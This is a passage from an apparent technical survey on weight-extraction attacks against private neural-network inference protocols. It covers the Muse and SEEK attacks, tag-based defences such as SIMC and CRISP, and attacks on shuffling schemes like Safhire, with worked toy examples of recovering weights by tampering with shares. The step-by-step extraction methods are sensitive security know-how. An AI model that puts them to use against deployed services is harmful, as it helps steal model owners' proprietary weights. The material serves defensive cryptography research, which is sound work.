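Lehmkuhl and colleagues turned this weakness into an extraction attack in 2021, when they introduced Muse. Without ReLU, a network would be a system of linear equations that a client could solve. A client that deviates from the protocol can cancel ReLU by adding a large number to ReLU's input and subtracting the same number from its output. For example, ReLU would normally turn −1 into 0. If the client adds 20, ReLU receives 19 and leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 20 restores the −1.

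The client can also force a neuron's output to zero by subtracting a large number before the ReLU. It can then add any number to set the output to that value.

With these two tricks, the client can recover all five parameters of the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) + 1, in five queries.

| Input | Added before ReLU | Added after ReLU | Output | What the client works out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
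| (0, 0) | −40 | 0 | 1 | The final constant is 1 |
| (0, 0) | −40 | 1 | 4 | The outgoing weight is 4 − 1 = 3 |
| (0, 0) | 20 | −20 | −2 | The neuron's constant is (−2 − 1)/3 = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 20 | −20 | 4 | The neuron's value is 1, so the first weight is 2 |
| (0, 1) | 20 | −20 | 10 | The neuron's value is 3, so the second weight is 4 |

In the third query of the toy protocol, which works modulo 101, the neuron's value is −1, represented as 100. The server's mask is 60, so the client's share is 40, but the client adds 20 and enters 60. The circuit adds the two shares, gets 120, reduces it to 19 and keeps it because it is positive. It then subtracts the server's new mask, 70, and the client receives 50. The client subtracts the 20 it added, encrypts 30 and sends it. The server adds 70 and gets 100, which stands for −1. It then multiplies by 3, adds 1 and returns −2, having received nothing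 unusual.

In the second query, the client places a 1 directly after ReLU, so the output is 4 for this network and would be 7 for the rescaled version, 6 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5) + 1. The client can therefore tell the two networks apart, which no honest client can do.

The client needs a rough idea of how large the hidden values are. In the toy protocol, a shift of 20 works only for values between −20 and 30, because a lower value stays negative after the shift and a higher one passes 50 and wraps around. Real protocols use much larger moduli, and the client can keep the hidden values small by choosing small inputs.

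If the client bypassed every ReLU at once in a deeper network, it would learn only the product of the weight matrices. It can instead recover the weights one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. It sets one neuron's output in the last hidden layer to 1 and the others to 0, and reads all the weights that leave that neuron from the logits. It then moves back one layer and does the same, bypassing the ReLUs in between and using the weights it already knows to solve for the new ones.

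A network with ten classes returns ten logits, so each query gives ten equations. If the next layer has 256 neurons, the client can set all but ten of them to zero, solve for ten weights, and repeat with another ten. Chen and Fan give the same rate for the Muse attack, one query for every n parameters of a network with n classes. The number of queries therefore depends on the number of parameters, not on depth itself. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that the attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack of the time.

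### Extraction from labels alone

The Muse attack recovers the weights from the logits, which a service could withhold by returning only labels. SEEK, the 2022 attack by Chen and Fan, works with labels alone. It adapts an idea from attacks on security hardware, in which an attacker disturbs one step of a computation and learns from whether the final result changes.

The client first creates a tie between two classes. It then makes two shifts that cancel out only if the hidden value is large enough, and checks whether the classes are still tied. The client learns the value by finding the point at which the shifts stop cancelling.

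In the running example, suppose the label is 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. An honest client sees the label 1 on every input. A client that deviates from the protocol can proceed as follows.

1. **Create a tie.** At the input (1, 1) the output is 16. The client doesn't know this, but it can add shifts to its share of the output before the two parties compute the label. The label is 1 with a shift of −15 and 0 with a shift of −16. At −16 the shifted output is exactly zero.
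2. **Try a cancelling pair.** The client subtracts 4 from the neuron's value before ReLU and adds 4 afterwards. The value is 5, so ReLU receives 1, and adding 4 restores the 5. The output doesn't change and the tie survives.
3. **Increase the shift until the tie breaks.** With a shift of 6, ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, and adding 6 gives 6 instead of 5. The output rises by 3 and the tie breaks. A shift of 5 is the largest that has no effect, so the neuron's value is 5.

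To test for a tie, the client makes two queries, one with the output unchanged and one with it raised by 1. At a tie, the first query returns the label 0 and the second returns 1. If a disturbance has moved the output away from the tie in either direction, both queries return the same label.

A negative value is even simpler to measure. The client adds a growing number before ReLU and nothing afterwards. ReLU outputs zero until the sum becomes positive, so if the value is −1, the tie breaks as soon as the added number exceeds 1.

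The client measures the neuron at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets −1, 1 and 3, so the neuron's constant is −1 and its weights are 2 and 4. It then silences the neuron and finds that shifting the output by −1 produces a tie, so the final constant is 1. If it also adds 1 after ReLU, the tie needs a shift of −4, so the outgoing weight is 3. The client now has all five parameters, even though the service gives the same answer to every honest query.

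With several classes, the label depends only on the differences between the logits, so part of the last layer stays hidden. If the last hidden layer has 64 neurons, Chen and Fan's method leaves 65 numbers undetermined, none of which affects any label. An honest client that sees only labels also can't determine the overall scale of the logits, but a deviating client can because it knows the size of the shifts it adds.

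SEEK can attack any layer without first recovering the others. The client replaces the outputs of the layer before the target with values it chooses. If all of these are zero, each neuron in the target layer takes the value of its constant. If only one is nonzero, the value also includes a single weight. Errors in one layer therefore don't carry over to the next, and several clients could divide the layers among themselves.

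Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters. SEEK needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and its average relative error was 6.68 × 10⁻⁶ for the constants and 4.35 × 10⁻⁵ for the weights. A convolution uses the same filter at every position, so Chen and Fan could make the same weight appear at many positions and shift all of these values together. This disturbed the tie more visibly, which made the measurements more accurate.

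The errors were mostly larger in layers closer to the output. In those layers, a shift occasionally changes both tied logits by nearly the same amount, so the tie remains when it should break. Chen and Fan suggest repeating the measurement from a different tie.

At 45.8 queries per parameter, copying the whole network would take about 536 million queries. The faster of the two hybrid protocols that Wei and colleagues used for comparison takes 145 seconds to run an image network. At that speed, the attack would take more than 2,400 years unless many queries ran in parallel. Chen and Fan tested a PyTorch version of the network and don't report running the attack through a private inference protocol. Their result shows that the attack works at great depth and with labels alone, but not how well it works with short fixed-point numbers.

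The method also works for some other activation functions. Leaky ReLU and ReLU6, which caps its output at 6, are made of straight pieces, so the attack is essentially the same. For a smooth function such as swish, which is almost straight for large inputs, the client can shift the values into that range.

### Which protocols are vulnerable

Both attacks require the client to hold a share that it can change between layers. The client holds such a share in the six systems that Lehmkuhl and colleagues list, including Gazelle and Delphi, and in newer designs such as *EncFormer*, in which the client decrypts masked values between blocks of a Transformer. The experiments with Muse and SEEK used image networks, so they don't show how many queries it would take to steal a Transformer.

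Shuffling the neurons before each joint step helps little, since Chen and Fan estimate that it makes SEEK harder only by a constant factor. Some systems deliberately show the client intermediate values and rely on shuffling to protect the weights. *Shuffling is Not Enough* describes an attack on these systems that needs no tampering.

The client can't change intermediate values in protocols that have no exchanges between layers. Under fully homomorphic encryption, the server has to refresh a deep network's ciphertexts during inference through a slow operation called bootstrapping, but it does this without the client. If the whole network is one garbled circuit, the client holds one random label for each wire and can't compute the label for the opposite value.

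A protocol that prevents tampering can still let the client choose a hidden value if that value is its official input. In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), the client enters the output of a Transformer layer instead of a sequence of words. A cheating client could enter numbers that no sequence of words would produce, and might learn something about the weights from the result. Checking that the client doesn't change its shares later wouldn't prevent this, because the client cheats only in choosing its input.

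### Tags that reveal a changed share

The usual remedy for hybrid protocols is to attach a tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), to every shared value v. The server chooses a secret number α, and the tag is α · v. The parties hold shares of both v and its tag, which are called authenticated shares.

In the toy protocol, suppose v is 8 and α is 7. The client's share of v is 49 and the server's is 60. The tag is 56, which they might share as 90 and 67. If the client adds 5 to its share of v, the value becomes 13 and the correct tag becomes 91. The shared tag is still 56, so the difference is 35 instead of zero. To hide the change, the client would have to add 35 to its share of the tag, but it can't calculate 35 without knowing that α is 7. The parties compute the difference in shared form, so the server learns whether the client has cheated without seeing v.

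The client could guess α, and in the toy protocol it would succeed about once in 100 attempts. Xu and colleagues give a bound on the chance of a correct guess in such protocols, which depends on the size of the modulus p. With a 44-bit modulus, the chance is below one in eight trillion.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues built Muse by adding such tags to Delphi. In Delphi, the client receives its share of each linear layer's output before it has an input, so Muse can check these shares in advance. Even with a tag, oblivious transfer would give the client circuit labels for any number it requested. Muse therefore replaces it with conditional disclosure of secrets, which gives the client usable labels only if its share matches the tag. When the real input arrives, the client has labels for the correct share and can't make labels for a different one.

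With its advance checks, Muse took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi to prepare for a query and sent about 20 times as much data. Once the input arrived, it took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long and sent 1.4 times as much data. Xu and colleagues put both computation and communication at 15 times Delphi's or more, which is consistent with the communication that Lehmkuhl and colleagues measured but not with their running times. Muse was still 13 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that were secure against cheating clients.

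### Cheaper checks

Almost 99% of Muse's communication comes from the non-linear layers. A garbled circuit works on individual bits, so multiplying a number by α inside it takes many gates, and Muse's workaround is also inefficient. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) produces the tag without this multiplication.

The circuit gives the client one label for each bit of the result, and SIMC uses these labels as decryption keys. For the bit worth 4, the server encrypts a random number under the label for 0, and the same random number plus 4α under the label for 1. The client can decrypt only the number that matches its label. If the result is 5 (101 in binary) and α is 7, the decrypted numbers add up to 35 (28 + 7) plus the server's random numbers. The client now has a share of 7 · 5 but knows neither factor.

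With a 44-bit modulus and 128-bit labels, Muse needs about 190 kilobytes per ReLU and SIMC about 4 kilobytes, according to formulas from Xu and colleagues. Both also need the garbled circuit itself. Chandran and colleagues report that SIMC was even faster than the best semi-honest system of the time.

Xu and colleagues reduced the overhead further in SIMC 2.0. ReLU multiplies a number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise, so they used the garbled circuit only to find the sign and did the multiplication with a more efficient protocol. This made the circuit about two thirds smaller. They also rearranged the encrypted data, which made the linear layers up to 17.4 times faster.

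*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) removes the garbled circuits altogether. It uses function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys the way additive sharing splits a number. To compute ReLU(x), the parties reveal x + r to each other, where r is a random mask that neither party knows and neither key reveals. Each party applies its own key to x + r, and the two results add up to ReLU(x). A second pair of keys produces the tag from the same x + r, so the tag needs no extra messages. For a 32-bit number, the whole exchange takes 64 bits.

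Fang and colleagues also save work in the linear layers, where earlier protocols processed each value and its tag separately. The encryption scheme they use can handle complex numbers, so they put the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part, and the server multiplies both at once.

At the end, the server multiplies each difference between the expected and actual tags by a random number and adds up the results. It releases its share of the prediction only if the total is zero. The client can still tamper along the way, but it never receives a prediction it could learn from.

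This table gives the overhead that each protocol's designers report. The comparisons use different networks and computers, so the gains can't simply be multiplied.

| Protocol | Compared with | Communication | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, preparation | Delphi | 20 times as much | 2.2 times as long |
| Muse, after the input arrives | Equivalent semi-honest protocol | 1.4 times as much | 1.7 to 2.2 times as long |
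| SIMC | Muse | 23 to 29 times less | Up to 11.4 times faster |
| SIMC 2.0 | SIMC | At least 1.3 times less in non-linear layers | 2.3 to 4.3 times faster |
| CRISP, seven-layer image network, after preparation | SIMC | 136 MB instead of 2,244 MB | 22.4 seconds instead of 34.5 |

The linear layers account for nearly all of CRISP's remaining resource use, at 135 of the 136 megabytes and 20.9 of the 22.4 seconds.

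The savings depend on someone creating the function keys honestly. Fang and colleagues propose a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party or a separate protocol secure against cheating. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) also adds a trust assumption by bringing in a helper. *Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the two parties create and check the keys themselves. With a 50-millisecond round trip, a session of generating and checking keys took 1.15 seconds, whether it produced one key or 64.

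In tests of seven kinds of cheating during key generation, the checks caught every attempt at six. For the seventh, they caught 105 of 200 attempts, exactly those in which one hidden bit was 1. A cheater therefore learns that bit by seeing whether the attempt is caught. The security proof explicitly allows for this small leak, which the best earlier protocol of this type also has.

Other recent protocols protect against cheating by either party. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) also uses function secret sharing. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this approach 1.5 to 2.7 times faster and cuts communication by two thirds for BERT-base, a Transformer that processes text. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading semi-honest systems once preparation is complete. Protection against tampering therefore now extends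 beyond small image networks, and in some systems it adds little to the time a user waits for an answer.

### Where the checks can fail

Many systems compute modulo a power of two because computers do this quickly, but it can weaken the tags by making some changes easier to hide. Modulo 8, for instance, adding 4 to a value changes the correct tag by 4α, which is zero whenever α is even, so the client would escape detection half the time. Designers can prevent this by computing values and tags with s extra bits, which reduces the client's chance of escaping detection to 2⁻ˢ. Fang and colleagues include this fix in their analysis, but they ran their experiments with 32-bit numbers in total, which leaves little room for extra bits.

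Fang and colleagues also left out one of the two checks in an earlier protocol that they built on. That check stops a client from changing values and learning about hidden ones from which changes make the server abort. They argue that this attack is unlikely to work on neural networks and that their final check would catch the changes anyway. The first argument relies on what typical networks look like, so it is weaker than a proof for every network.

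SIMC may have a weakness if developers combine it with optimisations that reuse garbled circuits. For each bit, the client has to know which of two encrypted numbers to open, but their order mustn't reveal the bit. This works if each garbled circuit is used only once. If a server reuses a circuit for several inputs, the client can compare the positions of the numbers it opens and may work out the values entering and leaving ReLU. It could then find the weights of each linear layer by linear regression. Fang and colleagues tested the regression step on one layer of a seven-layer network and recovered the weights with a mean squared error below 0.0001. SIMC's security proof covers the basic protocol, without reusable circuits.

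The same caution applies to published code. Lehmkuhl and colleagues describe their implementation of Muse as a prototype in which several components needed for full security are incomplete. A company that installed it as is would not get the guarantee they proved for the protocol.

### Ordinary queries still work

Authenticated shares ensure that the values inside the computation are those the network would produce from the client's input, but they do not restrict the input itself. A client can still choose inputs close to a kink, search for bends in the decision boundary or train a substitute, because every message it sends in these attacks is valid.

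In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) describe another attack, in which such a client changes an image slightly until the network misclassifies it, for instance so that a face-recognition system mistakes an ordinary user for an administrator. The client adds a faint, smooth pattern to the image and checks whether the score for the correct class falls. If it doesn't, the client subtracts the pattern instead, and then moves on to a finer one. The attack took three to eight times fewer queries than earlier attacks of the same kind.

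They call this client malicious, but it only chooses inputs and reads scores, so tags would not have reduced the attack's success rate. The attack even works on protocols that use fully homomorphic encryption, where the client has no shares to change. Their defence adds noise to the scores and to the layer before them, which makes it harder for the client to tell whether a small change helped. They report that this reduced the attack's success rate by about 92%.

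In the running example, a protocol such as Muse would block the query that silences the neuron and puts a 1 in its place, so the client could no longer tell whether the outgoing weight is 3 or 6. If the service returns numbers, the client could still recover the equivalent rescaled copy with about a dozen honest queries.

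## When the protocol itself shows the client intermediate values

Authentication tags stop a client from changing values it can't see, but some faster schemes show the client those values. The client decrypts the output of each linear layer, applies ReLU locally, encrypts the result and returns it for the next layer. This avoids the slowest part of private inference. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which non-linear layers took 75% to 90% of the running time, and say that schemes of this kind make Transformers tens of times faster.

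Without further protection, the client could recover every weight, because it would know each linear layer's inputs and outputs. Each layer would then be as easy to solve as the lab's risk score. In these schemes, the server therefore shuffles the outputs before the client sees them. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the client can apply it to the shuffled outputs, and the server restores the original order when the numbers come back.

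*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes Safhire, a system built on this idea. On ResNet-20, a small image network, Safhire took 114 seconds per image at its fastest setting, while Orion, which keeps the whole computation encrypted, took 866.5 seconds. A client trying to guess how a layer's 512 outputs were shuffled would face 512! possible orders, a number with more than a thousand digits.

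Safhire also relies on encryption noise, the small random errors that homomorphic encryption adds to every ciphertext. The Safhire paper argues that noise and shuffling together give the server's weights differential privacy, which would limit how much the outputs can reveal about them.

### Rounding away the noise

In July 2026 Jiseung Kim and Hyung Tae Lee posted *Shuffling is Not Enough*, an attack on this design. It works because the client can remove the noise by rounding. Safhire's numbers lie on a grid with a fixed step, and a ciphertext decrypts correctly only if its noise is less than half a step.

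Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, which compute 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 and 2x₁ + 4x₂ before ReLU. The step is 1, so the noise is always below 0.5. The client sends three vectors, and the server reshuffles the outputs for each one.

| Vector sent | True outputs | Shuffled outputs with noise | Rounded and sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 4, 2 | 4.3, 1.8 | 2, 4 |
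| (0, 1) | 0, 4 | 3.7, 0.1 | 0, 4 |

The client now knows the two constants and each column of weights with the constants added, but it doesn't know which number belongs to which neuron.

Kim and Lee's theorem covers a layer of any size. If every noise value is smaller than Δ and the step γ is at least 2Δ, a client can exactly recover the sorted constants and every sorted column of a layer with d inputs from d + 1 chosen vectors. Each vector is a probe of one layer, not a complete run of the network.

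Safhire can't avoid this condition by choosing different parameters, because correct decryption depends on it. No weaker condition would work. If the noise could exceed half a step, a reading of 3.6 might be a 4 with noise of −0.4 or a 3 with noise of 0.6, and no method could always tell which.

This is the minimum number of probes, since a client needs at least d to recover a layer without constants and d + 1 to recover the constants too. With fewer than d, some direction is at right angles to every vector the client has sent, and changing the weights along that direction changes none of the answers. In the toy layer, a client that has sent only (0, 0) and (1, 0) can't tell whether the second column is (−1, 4) or (5, 5).

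Rounding also invalidates the privacy argument. Differential privacy requires similar inputs to produce overlapping ranges of readings, so that an observer can't be sure which input caused a given reading. But in the toy layer, a reading of 4.3 can only come from a 4. Kim and Lee also object that the argument compares two inputs to the same network, when keeping the weights secret requires making two different networks hard to tell apart.

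### The tests

Kim and Lee ran their attack with real encryption on a ResNet-20 with 0.27 million parameters, and recovered the sorted columns of all 21 linear layers without error, using 5,712 probes. They then simulated the attack, without encryption, on eight larger networks trained on ImageNet, which had 600 convolutional layers in total and up to 58 million parameters each. They found no errors at 4, 8 or 12 bits of precision. They also found none at 8 bits in the 37 linear layers they tested in ViT-B/16, a Transformer for images with 86 million parameters.

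These tests confirm the theorem, but they are not attacks on Safhire as a client would use it. The encrypted test ran on Concrete, a public encryption library, rather than the software Safhire's designers wrote. The count of 5,712 probes also treats each convolution as a small matrix applied to one patch of the image. The first layer has 16 filters that each read 27 numbers, so it counts as a 16 × 27 matrix and takes 28 probes. In Safhire, the client submits the whole image and receives the outputs for all positions shuffled together. A single nonzero pixel can affect nine positions, so the client would see up to nine columns mixed together. The theorem still applies to the whole layer written as a single matrix, but for these images that matrix has 3,072 inputs instead of 27. Many of the extra probes would be redundant, but an attack on the full system could still need far more than 5,712.

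In every layer after the first, the server undoes the previous shuffle before applying the weights, which can move the client's single 1 to another position. If the shuffle stays the same, d probes still reach each column once. Kim and Lee rely on this, since they describe the shuffles as fixed within a session.

If the shuffle were fixed, however, a client could do better than their attack. Every column would arrive with its entries in the same order, so the client would know the whole matrix except for the order of its rows and columns. The row order of each layer would match the column order of the next, so the client could assemble the layers into an equivalent copy of the network.

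The October 2026 revision of the Safhire paper rules this out by giving each prediction its own session and counting the rounds within it. Each probe of a later layer then reaches a random column, and the client has to continue until it has seen them all. Kim and Lee prove that, for a layer with d columns, d(ln d + 3) probes are enough with at least 95% probability. For the widest layers of ResNet-20, which have 576 columns, that is about 5,400 probes. Their simulations needed between 58% and 87% of the predicted number. Each run passes through every layer, so a client could probe all of them in the same run.

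### Why sorted columns are not yet a copy

The attack reveals different amounts about different layers. In the first layer, the client chooses which input to set to 1, so it knows which column it has received but not the order of the entries. In the middle layers, it knows neither the order of the entries nor which column they come from. The server doesn't shuffle the last layer's outputs, because the client has to know which class each score belongs to. There the client gets complete columns with their entries in order, but doesn't know the order of the columns.

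Sorted columns aren't enough to reconstruct a working network, because each neuron needs one particular entry from each column. The toy layer's answers fit the true neurons, 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 and 2x₁ + 4x₂, as well as 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 and 2x₁, and two other pairs of neurons. For a 16 × 27 layer without constants, there are about 10³⁴⁶ ways to combine the sorted columns into neurons.

Sorted columns identify a network. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting points and could tell all of them apart by the sizes of their first-layer columns. They also correctly matched all 15 fine-tuned networks to the networks they came from. An owner might not want a client to learn that its private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one.

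The evidence that sorted columns help a client train a substitute is weaker. Adding the column sizes to ordinary training on 5,000 of ResNet-20's predictions raised the substitute's accuracy from 71.6% to 74.7%. But using the column sizes of a different network raised it to 74.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on anything secret about the target.

A client can easily recover some of the missing order. Biswas and colleagues themselves describe how a client could do this in the first layer by sending each vector again, doubled. In the toy layer, (2, 0) gives 4 and 7. A neuron's output changes by the same amount from (0, 0) to (1, 0) as from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The only output sequences that fit are 0, 2, 4 and 1, 4, 7, so the neuron with constant 0 has a first weight of 2 and the neuron with constant 1 has a first weight of 3. Repeating this for the second input recovers both neurons in full.

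This leak gives the client a working copy of the first layer. Biswas and colleagues don't regard it as serious because the client still doesn't know the order of the neurons, but a network's output doesn't depend on that order.

For later layers, they say that the client sees only mixtures of columns and learns no more than the overall distribution of the weights. Kim and Lee's attack refutes this, since a vector with a single 1 still has a single 1 after the shuffle and so selects a single column. Mixtures can even help the client. Sending (1, 1) to the toy layer gives 3 and 6 however the server shuffles the inputs, and only the true pair of neurons fits those numbers. Kim and Lee don't try to use mixtures to reassemble the middle layers, which would be much harder with hundreds of unlabelled columns.

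### An attack with honest messages

Li and colleagues recovered working weights from Transformers protected by shuffling. Their client follows the protocol exactly and chooses only its prompts. The server shuffles the hidden values differently each time, so the client must first work out which values correspond from one shuffle to the next.

The client can easily line up two sets of values if they are nearly the same. If it sees 5.01, 2.00 and 8.02 in one run and 8.00, 5.03 and 1.99 in another, it can match each number to its nearest neighbour. The protocol produces these small differences because it makes small random errors when it shortens numbers after multiplying them. The client couldn't produce them by editing its input, since it can't change a word by a tiny amount. Once the client has lined up enough sets of values, it can solve linear equations for the weights.

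The recovered matrices have their rows and columns in a different order from the originals but give the same results. Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m. With about a dollar's worth of queries, they recovered weights that differed from the originals by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² in L1 norm, which is based on the absolute differences between weights.

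### Would more noise help?

The revised Safhire paper appeared three months after Kim and Lee posted their attack. It doesn't cite their work or that of Li and colleagues, and it still says that existing attacks can't exploit shuffled values. But it is now more cautious about differential privacy, stressing that the guarantee holds only if the outputs are already private to some degree before shuffling, which the designers support with measurements but haven't proved. It offers server owners a choice between exact predictions, with shuffling as the only protection, and extra noise, which would give a formal guarantee but make the predictions less accurate.

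Kim and Lee had already measured how extra noise affects accuracy. With noise up to 100 times the limit for correct decryption, ResNet-20 kept its accuracy of 82.2%, and they could still identify all 20 networks. At 1,000 times the limit, they identified only one of the 20, but accuracy fell to 59.0%. The larger ResNet-50 became unusable somewhere between 30 and 70 times the limit.

They conclude that no amount of noise gives both secrecy and useful predictions. That is true if the aim is to prevent identification, but moderate noise makes the recovered weights less exact. At 100 times the limit, the largest error in a recovered column averaged 0.11, about 28 steps of the 8-bit grid. A client can reduce such errors by repeating probes and averaging the results, though halving the error takes about four times as many probes.

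### Query or deviation?

Whether Kim and Lee's client deviates from the protocol depends on the layer. In the first round, any vector is a legitimate input, even if it looks nothing like a photograph. By the fifth layer, the client is supposed to send the ReLU of the numbers it just decrypted. If it sends a single 1 and many zeros instead, it is no longer computing a prediction for its original image, and in Gazelle or Delphi this would count as deviating. Safhire describes a client that follows the protocol but also lets the client send arbitrary inputs in every round. Kim and Lee rely on this to call their probes admissible.

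A server could require a zero-knowledge proof with each message, to check that the client had applied ReLU correctly without learning the client's values. Kim and Lee accept that their theorem would not cover such a scheme. But the proofs wouldn't prevent probes of the first layer or affect the attack by Li and colleagues, in which the client follows the protocol.

Shuffling schemes also fail the ideal-world test when the client is honest. In Safhire, the client sees each layer's true outputs in a random order, and the simulator can't produce them without the weights.

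It is therefore more useful to ask which values a client can set and which it can see.

| Attack | Values the client sets | Values the client sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The network's input | The prediction |
| Muse attack and SEEK | The input, and shifts to hidden values | The prediction |
| Li and colleagues | The prompt | Shuffled hidden values and the prediction |
| Kim and Lee | The input to each linear layer | That layer's outputs, shuffled except in the last layer |

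In a shuffling scheme, an honest client sees intermediate values that a Gazelle client receives only in masked form, even if it cheats. Forcing the client to follow the protocol limits what it can set, but the client still sees the intermediate values. To hide them, the server has to keep them encrypted throughout or split them into shares, which brings back the computation or communication that shuffling was meant to save.

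## How much deviation adds

To a deviating client, the service is a function of the input and two lists of shifts. Chen and Fan write these as δy, for values entering a non-linear layer, and δz, for values leaving it. The running example has one neuron, so the function is

F(x₁, x₂, δy, δz) = 3 · (ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 + δy) + δz) + 1.

An honest client queries the same function with both shifts fixed at zero. A deviating client can always leave its shares unchanged, so it never needs more queries than an honest one. The number of queries it saves depends on the network. It saves none on the lab's linear risk score, because an honest client recovers the five parameters in five queries.

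### Where the factor of 312 comes from

Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that the Muse attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues. In the talk, the range is 24 to 312.

Dividing the 2020 paper's query counts by the number of weights gives the range in the talk. Extracting the 784-32-1 network took 2^19.2 queries for 25,120 weights, or 24 per weight. The 10-10-10-1 network took 2^16 queries for 210 weights, or 312 per weight. The other four networks fall in between if the weight count for one of them is corrected. The 10-20-20-1 network has 200 + 400 + 20 = 620 weights, so its figure should be 227 queries per weight. The paper lists it as having 420 parameters, which would give 334, above the range.

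This suggests that the Muse attack used one query per weight. That matches Chen and Fan's rate of one query for every n parameters, because all six networks have a single output (n = 1). The spread from 24 to 312 therefore comes entirely from the honest attack, which used 24 to 30 queries per weight on networks with one hidden layer and 92 to 312 on those with two or three.

In *FaultyGarble*, Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues report an attack that needs the same number of queries as the Muse attack. The client owns the chip that evaluates a garbled network, and fires a laser at it. One pulse turns an AND operation, which multiplies an input bit by a weight bit, into an exclusive-or. When the input bit is 0, the operation then outputs the weight bit instead of 0. Another pulse makes ReLU let negative values through. The attack requires physical access to the chip, but it works even on protocols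 that are secure against deviating clients, because their security proofs don't cover hardware faults.

### The fewest queries that could be enough

A client that solves for P unknown parameters from replies of n numbers each needs at least P/n queries; otherwise it has fewer equations than unknowns. The running example has five parameters and one output, so the minimum is five queries, which is the number the deviating client used. Better attacks by honest clients could narrow the gap, but better attacks by deviating clients can hardly widen it, because the Muse attack already achieves the minimum.

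A narrow layer raises the minimum number of queries. ResNet-18 returns 1,000 logits, but it computes them from only 512 hidden numbers, so a reply contains at most 512 independent values about the earlier layers. Recovering its 11.7 million parameters would then take at least about 22,000 queries instead of 11,700.

When queries return only labels, the number of bits each label can carry limits how few queries an attack needs. SEEK recovered ResNet-18's weights with an average relative error of 4.35 × 10⁻⁵, or about 14.5 bits per weight. A label chosen from 1,000 classes can carry almost 10 bits, so in theory 1.5 queries per weight could be enough. SEEK gets much less information from each label because it only checks whether a tie has survived, and each check takes two queries. At one bit per check, 14.5 bits take 29 queries. SEEK's actual average of 45.8 queries per weight includes finding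 the ties and the right range to search, so refining the method would probably save less than half of the queries.

The lower bound on queries is almost the same for an honest client, which has slightly fewer unknowns because it can't learn the neurons' scales. Counting equations therefore doesn't prove that tampering helps. The proof for the worst case comes from the contrived networks of Jagielski and colleagues, which output zero on almost every input. An honest client may have to try billions of inputs to find one with a nonzero output, while a deviating client can bypass the ReLUs that keep the output at zero and read the weights at about one query each. Ordinary trained networks have no such proof, and the ratios for them only compare the best known attacks.

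### The gap with newer attacks

Since 2021, honest attacks have reached deeper networks and services that return only labels, but they use many more queries per parameter than in 2020. Liu and colleagues used about 930 million queries, or roughly 37,000 per weight, to extract the CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. They used about 300 million, or roughly 44,000 per weight, for a digit network of the same depth and width. The label-only attack by Ito and colleagues took about 390,000 queries per weight with four hidden layers and 7.6 million with six.

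The table lists the best known attacks by goal and output. An attack that recovers the original weights also provides an equivalent copy, so the table lists the deviating client only under weight recovery, the harder goal.

| Goal and output | Client | Queries per parameter | Largest network | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, logits | Honest | Impossible | None | Outputs don't reveal the neurons' scales |
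| Original weights, logits | Deviating, Lehmkuhl and colleagues | 1/n for n logits | About 6 million parameters | Semi-honest hybrid protocol |
| Original weights, labels | Honest | Impossible | None | Outputs don't reveal the neurons' scales |
| Original weights, labels | Deviating, Chen and Fan | 46 | 11.7 million parameters, 18 layers | Tested in PyTorch, outside a protocol; part of the last layer stays hidden |
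| Equivalent copy, numbers | Honest, Carlini and colleagues | 24 to 312 | 100,480 parameters with one hidden layer, 4,020 with two | 64-bit arithmetic, known architecture |
| Equivalent copy, numbers | Honest, Liu and colleagues | 37,000 to 44,000 | 25,000 parameters, eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | 64-bit arithmetic, known architecture; accurate on about three quarters of inputs |
| Equivalent copy, numbers, many wide layers | Honest | No complete attack known | None | |
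| Equivalent copy, labels | Honest, Ito and colleagues | 390,000 to 7.6 million | 14,000 parameters, six hidden layers of 16 neurons | High-precision arithmetic, known architecture; over 98% agreement on random inputs |
| Equivalent copy, labels, many wide layers | Honest | No complete attack known | None | |
| High agreement, labels | Honest, Oliynyk and colleagues | 0.002 | 21 million parameters | Suitable images; 97% agreement on test images |

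The figure of six million parameters comes from Lehmkuhl and colleagues, who say they tested networks with 60 times as many parameters as those in the 2020 attack. They also say their networks were 100 times deeper, but Chen and Fan list the deepest of them as having ten layers.

For numerical outputs, tampering now reduces the number of queries by far more than a factor of 312. The digit network that Liu and colleagues copied has 6,728 weights and one output, so a deviating client would need about 6,700 queries, 44,000 times fewer than an honest one. The CIFAR-10 network returns ten logits from eight hidden neurons, so a deviating client could solve for eight weights at a time and finish in about 3,100 queries, 300,000 times fewer. The savings have grown because honest attacks now work on deep networks where the 2020 attack failed altogether, and tampering helps most on those networks. The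 honest attacks haven't become less efficient.

### Direct access to each layer

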